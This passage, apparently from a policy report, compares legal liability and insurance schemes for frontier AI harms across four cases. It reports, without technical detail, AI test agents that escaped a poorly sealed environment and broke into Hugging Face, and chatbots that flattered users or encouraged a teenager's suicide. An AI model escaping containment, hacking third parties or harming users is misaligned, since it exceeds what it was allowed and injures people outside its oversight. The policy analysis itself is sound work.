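| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer buys the basic one. Under negligence, the developer buys the advanced programme if that is what the court expects. If the court expects the comprehensive programme, the developer buys the basic one, because meeting the standard costs more than risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore gives less incentive to adopt the best programme than he suggests. A developer with $50 billion would buy the comprehensive programme under either rule.

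Negligence also covers only dangers that a court would expect the developer to guard against. If nobody could have foreseen a failure, its victims would receive some of the developer's assets only under strict liability.

### Punitive damages in smaller cases

Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for frontier AI, proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, to charge developers for the largest risks while they can still pay.

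Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is $1 billion of expected harm. The weakness that could cause the disaster also has a 10% chance of first causing a minor incident, such as a break-in that costs a company $5 million. If the court in the minor case would award $10 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected punitive damages are $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster, so it has a reason to make the release safer. An award for the Hugging Face break-in would depend on what agents that had escaped in this way might have done elsewhere.

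The method requires someone to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If a jury thought the chance was 1 in 1,000, the award would be $100 billion. The method also does nothing about a disaster that happens without a smaller incident first.

American law is another obstacle. The Restatement reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, including "reckless indifference to the rights of others", so a careful developer would not owe them for an unforeseen failure. Weil's proposal would require courts or legislatures to change that rule. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, which would limit the award in this example to about $45 million.

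If the law did change, shareholders would bear most of the cost, since California, for example, does not let companies insure against punitive damages. But the money would go to the victims of the minor incident, with none set aside for victims of the disaster.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could provide that reserve, but insurers have been withdrawing from AI. Most American businesses have a general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions apply to any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big I. The main form removes cover for bodily injury,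 property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, a lawyer said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, and Berkley's proposed wording would apply to any use of AI, according to The Decoder. Berkley calls its exclusion "absolute" (Jones Day, 2026). Insurers pointed to lawsuits such as a solar company's claim for at least $110 million from Google over an AI-generated search summary.

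These exclusions matter most to deployers. If the maker of the health app that Carla used had a policy with the new exclusion, the policy would not cover her poisoning. Many businesses may not realise this. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She runs a company that sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in the problem, but law firms describe the same trend. Fenwick, for example, finds that insurers define their AI cover more often through exclusions than through express inclusion.

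A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The start-up Testudo has launched a policy for businesses that use generative AI, according to S&P Global. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has advertised cover of up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents, which would be enough to cover the harm from many wrong doses but not from a serious attack on a power company.

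Frontier developers are not well covered either. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. The $100 million that Hugging Face's chief executive reportedly demanded would use up a third of that $300 million. A cyber-risk specialist at Aon, OpenAI's broker, said the insurance industry lacked enough capacity to cover model providers. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

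In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic said that its insurance might not be enough for a catastrophic AI incident and that there might be no single insurer able to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurers might also lack the expertise to cover such losses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay for (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Shareholders therefore already pay for part of some large losses, and buyers of the new shares have been warned that they could pay for much larger ones.

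### Making insurance compulsory

Lawmakers could require developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would then pay for possible disasters through annual premiums, and victims would be guaranteed a minimum sum. However, a company may take less care once someone else covers its losses, a problem known as moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance makes companies safer despite moral hazard. Insurers can pay for safety research, inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless or refuse to cover it. Trout concludes that these measures work best for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent such harm.

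The type of insurer also matters. American Nuclear Insurers covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. Mutual insurers, which belong to their customers, also have a good record because the members benefit from one another's safety. Competing general insurers have less reason to pay for safety research, since a rival can then offer the safer client a cheaper policy.

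Trout rejects a broad requirement for many AI companies to carry about $100 million of insurance each, because insurers would exclude the worst disasters, as they usually exclude war, nuclear accidents and the failure of critical infrastructure. The largest developers would also use captives, which are insurance companies they own, so no outsider would check their work. Trout instead proposes requiring only the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions or captives.

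The market would not supply this cover by itself. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with at most about 0.5% for typical cyber policies. Trout expects no offers above roughly $500 million. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, or threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly.

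Even at an annual premium of 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. This is under half a percent of the $47 billion annual rate of sales that Anthropic reported in May 2026, so passing it on to customers would barely raise their prices. If the 10% reflected the real risk, insurers would expect to pay out the full $2 billion about once every ten years. Much of the premium probably reflects their uncertainty instead.

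Insurance can pay for a failure that nobody foresaw, as German drug insurers do, but only if the policy covers it. Trout finds that insurers have managed uncertain risks reasonably well once they knew about them. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks and long pandemic lockdowns. A list of named catastrophes would also leave out dangers that nobody had considered, so lawmakers should define catastrophes by the damage they do rather than by their cause.

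This evidence comes from other industries, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger insurance market. But Trout also concluded, less conveniently for that market, that being judgment-proof is not the main problem. A race for market share and overconfident founders may matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, which is roughly the most insurance any company can buy.

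Trout also prefers strict liability. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry would benefit from keeping safety standards low, because its clients owe nothing if they meet them. Ramakrishnan recommends the opposite, but the two positions are compatible because negligence has an advantage where damages exceed what a developer can pay, and insurance reduces that shortfall.

### The cap on nuclear liability

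Nuclear power has combined insurance with shared payment since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers were unwilling to cover the worst possible accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from liability.

Since 2024 each large American nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, whichever plant failed. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, so with roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total a little over $16 billion. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full contributions could take more than six years.

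Under the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear industry's liability for an accident stops at about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further measures, which could mean taxpayers' money, but the Act does not guarantee full compensation. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the cap makes quick payment easier without reducing the harm an accident could do. The cap also removes the operators' financial reason to prevent damage above that amount. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power plant, cost the insurers only about $70 million, so no accident has yet drawn on the layer of coverage that operators share.

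The Act deals with unforeseen failures better than ordinary negligence law. If the regulator declares an accident extraordinary, operators give up most of their defences, including the defence that they were careful. Insurers and the other operators then pay, and electricity customers bear some of the cost through their bills.

An AI version of the nuclear fund would have far fewer contributors. Five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match its $16 billion. The richest could afford this, but the fund would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion disaster. Lawmakers should not copy the nuclear cap on liability without better evidence of how large AI disasters could be, because developers would bear no loss above the cap, and nobody knows where to set it.

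### Making rival developers pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should pay the rest, without a cap. American states use a similar arrangement when an insurer fails, with the surviving insurers paying its policyholders.

Each rival's share of the losses would depend on how risky it is, estimated from figures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Every developer would have a reason to watch the others, share safety tools and agree on common standards. Friedman suggests that the law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. Rivals also learn from the first developer's failure without paying for it, and the arrangement would partly correct that unfairness.

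To limit moral hazard, Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend all its own money before its rivals contribute. But a bankrupt company could lose its safety staff, and its technology could go to a less careful owner. A law could therefore require rivals to start paying sooner, and treat their payments as a loan that the company has to repay.

The formula for the shares is weak because a developer could reduce its share by training a smaller model but not by testing the same model more carefully. Rivals would also struggle to check each other's unreleased models, because these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test, so a competitor could hardly have stopped the attack sooner.

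If rivals had to cover the harm a developer couldn't pay for, they might not be able to pay either. Suppose a developer with $200 billion causes $500 billion of harm. Four equally risky rivals would each owe $75 billion, while investors were selling shares in every AI company. The developer that caused the disaster might also be abroad, with no assets that an American court could reach.

Shared liability also begins only after a court finds the first developer liable, and Friedman acknowledges that it would have little effect if courts rarely did so. Under negligence, the first developer would not be liable for an unforeseeable failure, so its rivals would owe nothing. Adding strict liability for catastrophes would solve this, and the rivals' shareholders would then pay for a failure that neither the rivals nor the responsible company could have predicted.

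### The government as last resort

Governments usually help after a disaster whether or not they have promised to, so taxpayers already bear part of the risk. Developers that expect this help have less reason to prevent a catastrophe. An explicit guarantee could reduce this problem if the government charged for it. Trout suggests charging risk-based premiums to cover disasters too large for private insurers, and spending the money on safety research and similar work. The premiums would not compensate anyone for human extinction, but they would make developers pay something for creating that risk. Anthropic's filing mentions the risk, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

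Setting the premium would be as hard for a government as for an insurer. The American terrorism insurance programme avoids this difficulty by charging nothing in advance. The government pays 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion a year, and can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on business policies. The surcharge spreads the cost among all insured businesses, including those that had nothing to do with the attack.

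*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) leaves open whether public money should support private AI companies. Vaccines benefit the wider public, which helps to justify public compensation for the injuries they cause, but many uses of AI benefit mainly the developer and its customers. A government guarantee could therefore pay the victims while the company's owners lose their whole investment. The government would take the company's remaining assets and charge other developers for part of the shortfall.

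The table applies the remedies to a $100 billion disaster that nobody foresaw. The developer can pay $40 billion, and four other equally risky developers can also pay. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The table excludes punitive damages because the developer would have paid them in an earlier case.

| Rule | Developer's shareholders | Other payers | Unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the developer was careful | 0 | 0 | 100 |
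| Strict liability alone | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Strict liability with $2 billion of compulsory insurance | 40 | 2 from insurers | 58 |
| A copy of the nuclear scheme | 3 | 13 from insurers and rivals | 84 |
| Strict liability shared with rivals | 40 | 60 from rivals | 0 |
| Strict liability with a full state guarantee | 40 | 60 from taxpayers | 0 |

Customers would pay part of the insurance and nuclear-style contributions through higher prices. They would be less likely to pay the $60 billion owed by rivals, since a developer that raised prices to cover an old debt could lose business to a newcomer that did not share it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether newcomers should also contribute. Requiring them to contribute might keep some out of the market, while exempting them could lead investors to move their money out of the companies responsible for the debt.

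## Liability regimes proposed for frontier AI, compared on the same cases

Insurers and rival developers would pay for an AI disaster only if some rule first made the responsible developer liable. Scholars, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed several such rules. Some would strengthen negligence law, while others would impose strict liability on frontier developers or classify AI models as products. One Senate bill covers only hacking by AI agents. Another proposal would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they pass outside checks.

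### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but he thinks courts should change negligence law in two ways for AI. One change would make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, ordinary negligence law requires the family to find evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan expects them to find enough, given how badly the model behaved, but the search is expensive and its outcome uncertain, so some families settle for less or never sue. Under his malfunction rule, a claimant who showed that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find in the claimant's favour but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

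Courts already infer fault from the nature of some accidents. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault without studying the car's data, as the law professor Anat Lior explains in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

The other change concerns purely financial or emotional harm, which negligence law rarely requires companies to take care to avoid causing. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may have had no duty to protect the customer from that loss, and the agent cannot owe the customer anything because it is not a person. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". He would require developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. This would help Hugging Face a lot, because its losses were mostly financial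 and a human intruder would have committed a crime. Negligence also covers internal tests, which Ramakrishnan counts as an advantage over product liability.

Third parties could sue on the same terms as users. Both groups would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, so the malfunction rule would do little to help people who acted on ChatGPT's flattery.

A clear malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness for a chatbot than for a car, because even a careful developer's model sometimes fails badly. Suppose one of ten developers with equally popular chatbots is careless, and its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose ten times as often as each of the others. It then produces 10 of every 19 such answers, so any one of them is only slightly more likely than not to come from the careless developer. With one careless developer among 20, its share falls to 10 of every 29, or about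 a third.

The rule could work anyway, because the developer has the missing evidence. A developer that had replayed 12,000 dosage conversations before release could show the jury its results and would probably win, while one with no records would probably lose. The rule would therefore give companies a reason to test and to keep the results. Anna, who took her dose before anyone knew of the fault, would still recover nothing from a developer that had tested and kept its results.

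### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous however careful people are. Under the Third Restatement, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The Second Restatement instead listed six factors, including whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its danger.

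Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. She has to persuade the judge that the activity is abnormally dangerous, and show that she suffered the kind of harm that makes it so. If a blasting company's truck runs her over, for example, she still has to prove negligence. An AI developer could not defend itself by arguing that a particular fault was undiscoverable, as long as the general danger was foreseeable.

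*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026) applies the ultrahazardous-activity doctrine to the Hugging Face break-in. Models are rapidly getting better at hacking, and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect, so some danger to other people's computer systems remains whatever a developer does. The doctrine would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro concedes that it has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss, so Hugging Face would need a court to extend it.

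The common-usage test is another obstacle. Only a few companies train frontier models, but the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common usage even if a single company does it, because the wires reach most homes. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users looks similar, unlike a test in which thousands of agents practise hacking, so the doctrine fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than the wrong-dose case.

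The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Porcaro answers that state legislatures can adopt the rule themselves. According to Liu, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to consider making developers pay, regardless of fault, when their agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Ohm was testifying at the hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, but that rule would probably not have covered Hugging Face.

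Porcaro also suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it might share liability. That is harder to defend, because a blasting company chooses its explosives and where to set them off, while a bookkeeping company cannot inspect the model behind its assistant.

### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures on July 24, 2026, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) describes the bill as applying the existing rule on ultrahazardous activities to the most powerful AI systems. Under Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the state would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to apply the common-usage test.

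The bill covers only catastrophic harm. It applies when a developer's models kill at least 100 people, substantially injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count whether they happen in one event or add up over 12 months.

Above those thresholds, the injured person has to prove only that the model caused the harm. Users and third parties can sue, and no contract can limit their claims. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Ramakrishnan notes that California already bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Deployers owe nothing under the bill, and a developer could not use an indemnity clause to pass its liability on to the bookkeeping company.

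The bill generally holds a developer liable even for failures it could not have discovered before release, but one clause could create an exception. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), the bill makes the developer liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years. If courts read that clause as a limit, a developer that gave up control of its model by publishing the weights would have an excuse for unforeseeable catastrophes.

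The bill applies only to a developer that has both carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and built or controlled a frontier model. Coverage depends on the company's past runs, not on the model that caused the harm, so a company that had exceeded the threshold once would still be covered for a later model trained with less computing. A company that had never exceeded it would owe nothing under the bill, even if its model were equally dangerous.

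This gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithms improve by about 400% a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train one year could be matched the next with 2 × 10^25.

The threshold could also put liability on the wrong company. Suppose a developer cheaply trains a dangerous model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation. If that developer has never done a large training run, the bill does not cover it. The rival might have to pay for harm the copy causes, because the bill includes the maker of the original model among those responsible, though the rival could argue that its contribution was too remote.

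Legislators could close the gap by dropping the computing test, since the bill already requires a frontier model to be capable of catastrophic harm. The 10^26 figure is in square brackets in the draft, so each state would have to consider it anyway.

General strict liability for AI faces the objection that it would deter useful work. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, has some sympathy for strict liability in civil cases but points out that it usually applies to activities with one narrow purpose. Society loses little when liability deters some transport of nuclear waste, but AI has far more uses that could be lost. The bill's thresholds address much of this objection, because a developer that owes nothing for a single wrong dose would not reduce its liability under the bill by refusing to discuss medicines.

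The bill therefore does not help people harmed in smaller numbers. It preserves their other claims, such as negligence, but those claims fail when nobody could have found the fault. The bill also does not require insurance, so a developer could still have too little money to pay the victims of a very large disaster.

### Product liability by statute

The institute's other model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle whether a chatbot is a product by declaring frontier models to be products even when people use them through the internet. It also treats their outputs as part of the product, whether or not anyone foresaw them. A patient would then not lose her claim just because the fault was in text.

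She would still have to prove a defect under her state's existing law. The bill adds factors for the court to consider, including whether someone could have stopped the model in time, how the developer protected and monitored it, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. Developers must keep their test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If any are missing, the court may assume they would have counted against the developer.

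Courts would consider whether the fault was discoverable given the state of the art when the developer acted, but an undiscoverable fault alone would not excuse a developer whose controls or tests had fallen short. Anna's chance of winning would be good if the developer had never tested dosage conversations and poor if it had.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, covers all AI systems, not only frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) quotes Hawley comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker.

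The bill makes a developer liable if an injured person proves that careless design caused her injury, that the developer failed to give a reasonable warning, or that the product did not meet an express promise. The developer is also liable, even if it took every possible care, if she proves that the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it, a phrase taken from section 402A of the Restatement.

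If the fault was undiscoverable, the result depends on which of the four claims Anna brings. A design claim requires a foreseeable risk and, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, a safer alternative. A warning claim requires that the developer should have foreseen the risk, given what was scientifically known when the product left its control. A hosted chatbot may never leave its developer's control, so Anna could argue, as she could under the German bill, that knowledge gained after her injury counts.

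The strict claim does not require a plaintiff to prove that the harm was foreseeable or that a safer alternative existed. If courts read it literally, Anna could recover, and few plaintiffs would bring the design claim, which is harder to prove. Judges might decide that Congress could not have intended this result, and add the knowledge requirement that most states attached to section 402A.

The AI LEAD Act would help teenagers' families more clearly. It would cover misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee and presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. It would make unreasonable liability limits in a developer's terms unenforceable. It would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. If the developer were bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer would be liable in its place.

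Another federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A duty limited to foreseeable harm would not help the first victims of an unforeseeable fault.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason about the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill, objects that such laws would hold back American AI and the economy. Evidence from other industries supports this objection mainly for very high or unpredictable liability, and a product liability rule that requires a defect is more moderate than general strict liability.

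Ramakrishnan objects more specifically that product liability was designed for things companies sell, so it may not cover a model that its developer only tests, or one that someone steals. It also directs a jury's attention to the finished product and its customers, and away from the developer's procedures and the other people those procedures endanger. The institute's bill addresses some of this by making security and testing part of deciding whether a product is defective, and by counting a company's own use of a model as deployment. The AI LEAD Act also counts people who build a system for their own use as developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, but its main tests still depend on what the product was like when the developer sold or distributed it.

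### Liability for hacking by agents

The main federal hacking law is hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, would not bring a charge under the current law.

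Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). In announcing it, Hawley said companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

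Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so the victim would have to prove more than in a negligence suit. A developer that could not have discovered the danger would owe nothing. Third parties would benefit most, since agents break into their systems.

The bill's main weakness is its high standard, but that standard should become easier to meet with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they might. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer that ran hacking agents in a badly sealed environment would struggle to claim it was surprised, so the law would protect later victims better than the first one. That protection would also depend on someone noticing the intrusion. According to Slabe, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the break-in and found three intrusions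 it had missed.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such a bill would help an injured third party more than one that makes developers liable only for recklessness.

Victims do not always want to sue. Slabe reports that Hugging Face had not sued by late August and was working with OpenAI on the repairs, which made commercial sense for a smaller company. Slabe therefore proposes a criminal offence modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. A company would be guilty if its AI caused serious harm, whether in an internal test or after release, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The court could order the company to withdraw the model. Slabe rejects strict liability for this offence because convicting a company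 that had done everything right would make a conviction mean less. Victims would need a separate claim to get compensation.

After the break-in, OpenAI asked lawmakers for preventive measures. It asked California to require stronger security and the monitoring of new models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). It also supported a federal plan for outside reviews of AI systems (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Closer monitoring might have caught the agents sooner, but neither proposal would have covered the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up.

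### Immunity in exchange for certification

Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies to check frontier developers against a higher standard of care than the law now requires. Developers could choose whether to join, and nobody could bring a tort claim against a certified developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. Ball expects ordinary regulators to adapt too slowly to models that change almost every week. Ball wants the private bodies to compete over methods and cost, with safeguards to stop them from competing to be lenient.

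Someone harmed by misuse could sue only the user, whatever she could prove about the developer, including that it could have discovered the weakness the user exploited. Existing law would still govern claims that do not involve misuse.

Third parties have the most to lose. If a fraudster tricked a certified developer's chatbot into running a scam, the victims would have a claim against the fraudster, whom they might never find. The families in Tumbler Ridge would probably have to sue the attacker's estate. Third parties never agreed to this exchange, and their only benefit would be whatever safety the checks provided.

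Ball can reply that certified developers would already have met a higher standard than negligence requires, so most of the claims that immunity blocks would have failed anyway. That is a good answer if the certifiers do their work well, but if one is lax, immunity protects a careless developer from a lawsuit that would have succeeded. Congress paired its protection for vaccine makers with a compensation fund, and a certification law could include one too.

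Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a narrower immunity for AI tools that licensed professionals use. The developer would have to publish a model card (a description of the model and its limits) and its main design specifications, according to the news site PYMNTS. A patient injured by a doctor who relied on such a tool would sue the doctor. This works for faults that the card describes. If the fault was unknown, the doctor may not have been careless, and the patient could have no claim against anyone.

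Lawmakers could also leave the matter to contracts. Two companies that understand a risk can often divide it sensibly. For instance, the bookkeeping company might accept a liability cap in return for a lower price. Both of the institute's bills would void clauses that make others cover the developer's liability, which could prevent some sensible bargains. But even a fair contract between two companies does not settle what either owes the wholesaler.

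### The proposals applied to the four cases

The table shows whether each proposal would help the injured person or company recover compensation from the developer. It assumes that each proposal is law and covers the case, and that the claimant can prove that the model caused the harm. Ben is the patient who was injured after the dosage fault became known but before the developer corrected it.

| Proposal | Flattery update | Adam Raine's death | Hugging Face break-in | Rare dangerous dose |
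|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | No, for most users | Probably | Probably | Anna: only if the developer was careless. Ben: probably |
| Strict liability under the existing doctrine | No | Doubtful | Yes, if courts extend it beyond physical harm | Doubtful |
| Catastrophic-harm bill | No | Only if the developer's models killed 100 people in 12 months | No | Only if its models injured 500 people in 12 months |
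| Institute's product liability bill | No, for most users | Probably | Possibly | Anna: possibly. Ben: probably |
| AI LEAD Act | Possibly | Probably | Probably not in its own name | Anna: possibly. Ben: probably |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | No | No | Yes, if OpenAI was reckless | No |
| Certification with immunity | No change | No claim, if his use counted as misuse | No change | No change |

The catastrophic-harm bill has the strictest rule but helps in the fewest cases. The dosage fault injures about 18 people a year, so a developer would need 28 faults of that size to reach the bill's threshold of 500 injuries in 12 months. But the bill adds up the injuries from all of a developer's models, so Anna could win if enough other people had been hurt in unrelated ways during the same period. The 500th injury would make the developer liable for all 500, at a cost of $20 million if each involved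 a $40,000 hospital stay. The developer might be the only one who knew how close it was to the threshold, and the bill, unlike the institute's product bill, does not require it to keep records.

The same counting rule could cover the suicide cases. If ChatGPT contributed to 100 deaths in a year, each family could sue without proving carelessness or a defect. California's 33 coordinated cases are far fewer than that, and a family would have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the other deaths as well as to its relative's.

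The two bills that seem most likely to help Hugging Face would do little for it. The catastrophic-harm bill excludes it because the break-in did not disrupt critical infrastructure and cost far less than $1 billion. If the agents had shut down a hospital network instead, the hospital could have recovered damages without proving fault. The AI LEAD Act's headings mention harm to businesses, but the bill lets only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers sue. An attorney general could bring a case over the break-in, although OpenAI would reply that it had not sold or distributed the agents.

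In the Raine case, certification could take away a claim the family now has. OpenAI has already cited its terms of use to argue that Adam misused ChatGPT. If a certification law let developers define misuse in their terms of use, they could widen their immunity by adding to those terms. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting misuse to deliberate attempts to harm someone else.

The flattery column is nearly empty because most of the losses were financial. The developer's knowledge is not the obstacle here, since OpenAI could have found the fault with existing tests. The table assumes that users can prove the chatbot caused their losses. Few could, and in practice that would defeat most claims under the AI LEAD Act too.

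Anna has no certain claim under any of the proposals. Her best chance is the strict liability claim in the AI LEAD Act, if judges read its wording literally. Her next best chance is a jury that distrusts the developer's account of its tests. The other proposals either depend on something the developer could have known or done, or cover only harms of a different kind or size.

The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The institute's bills have no such deadline, but they take effect only if a state adopts them.
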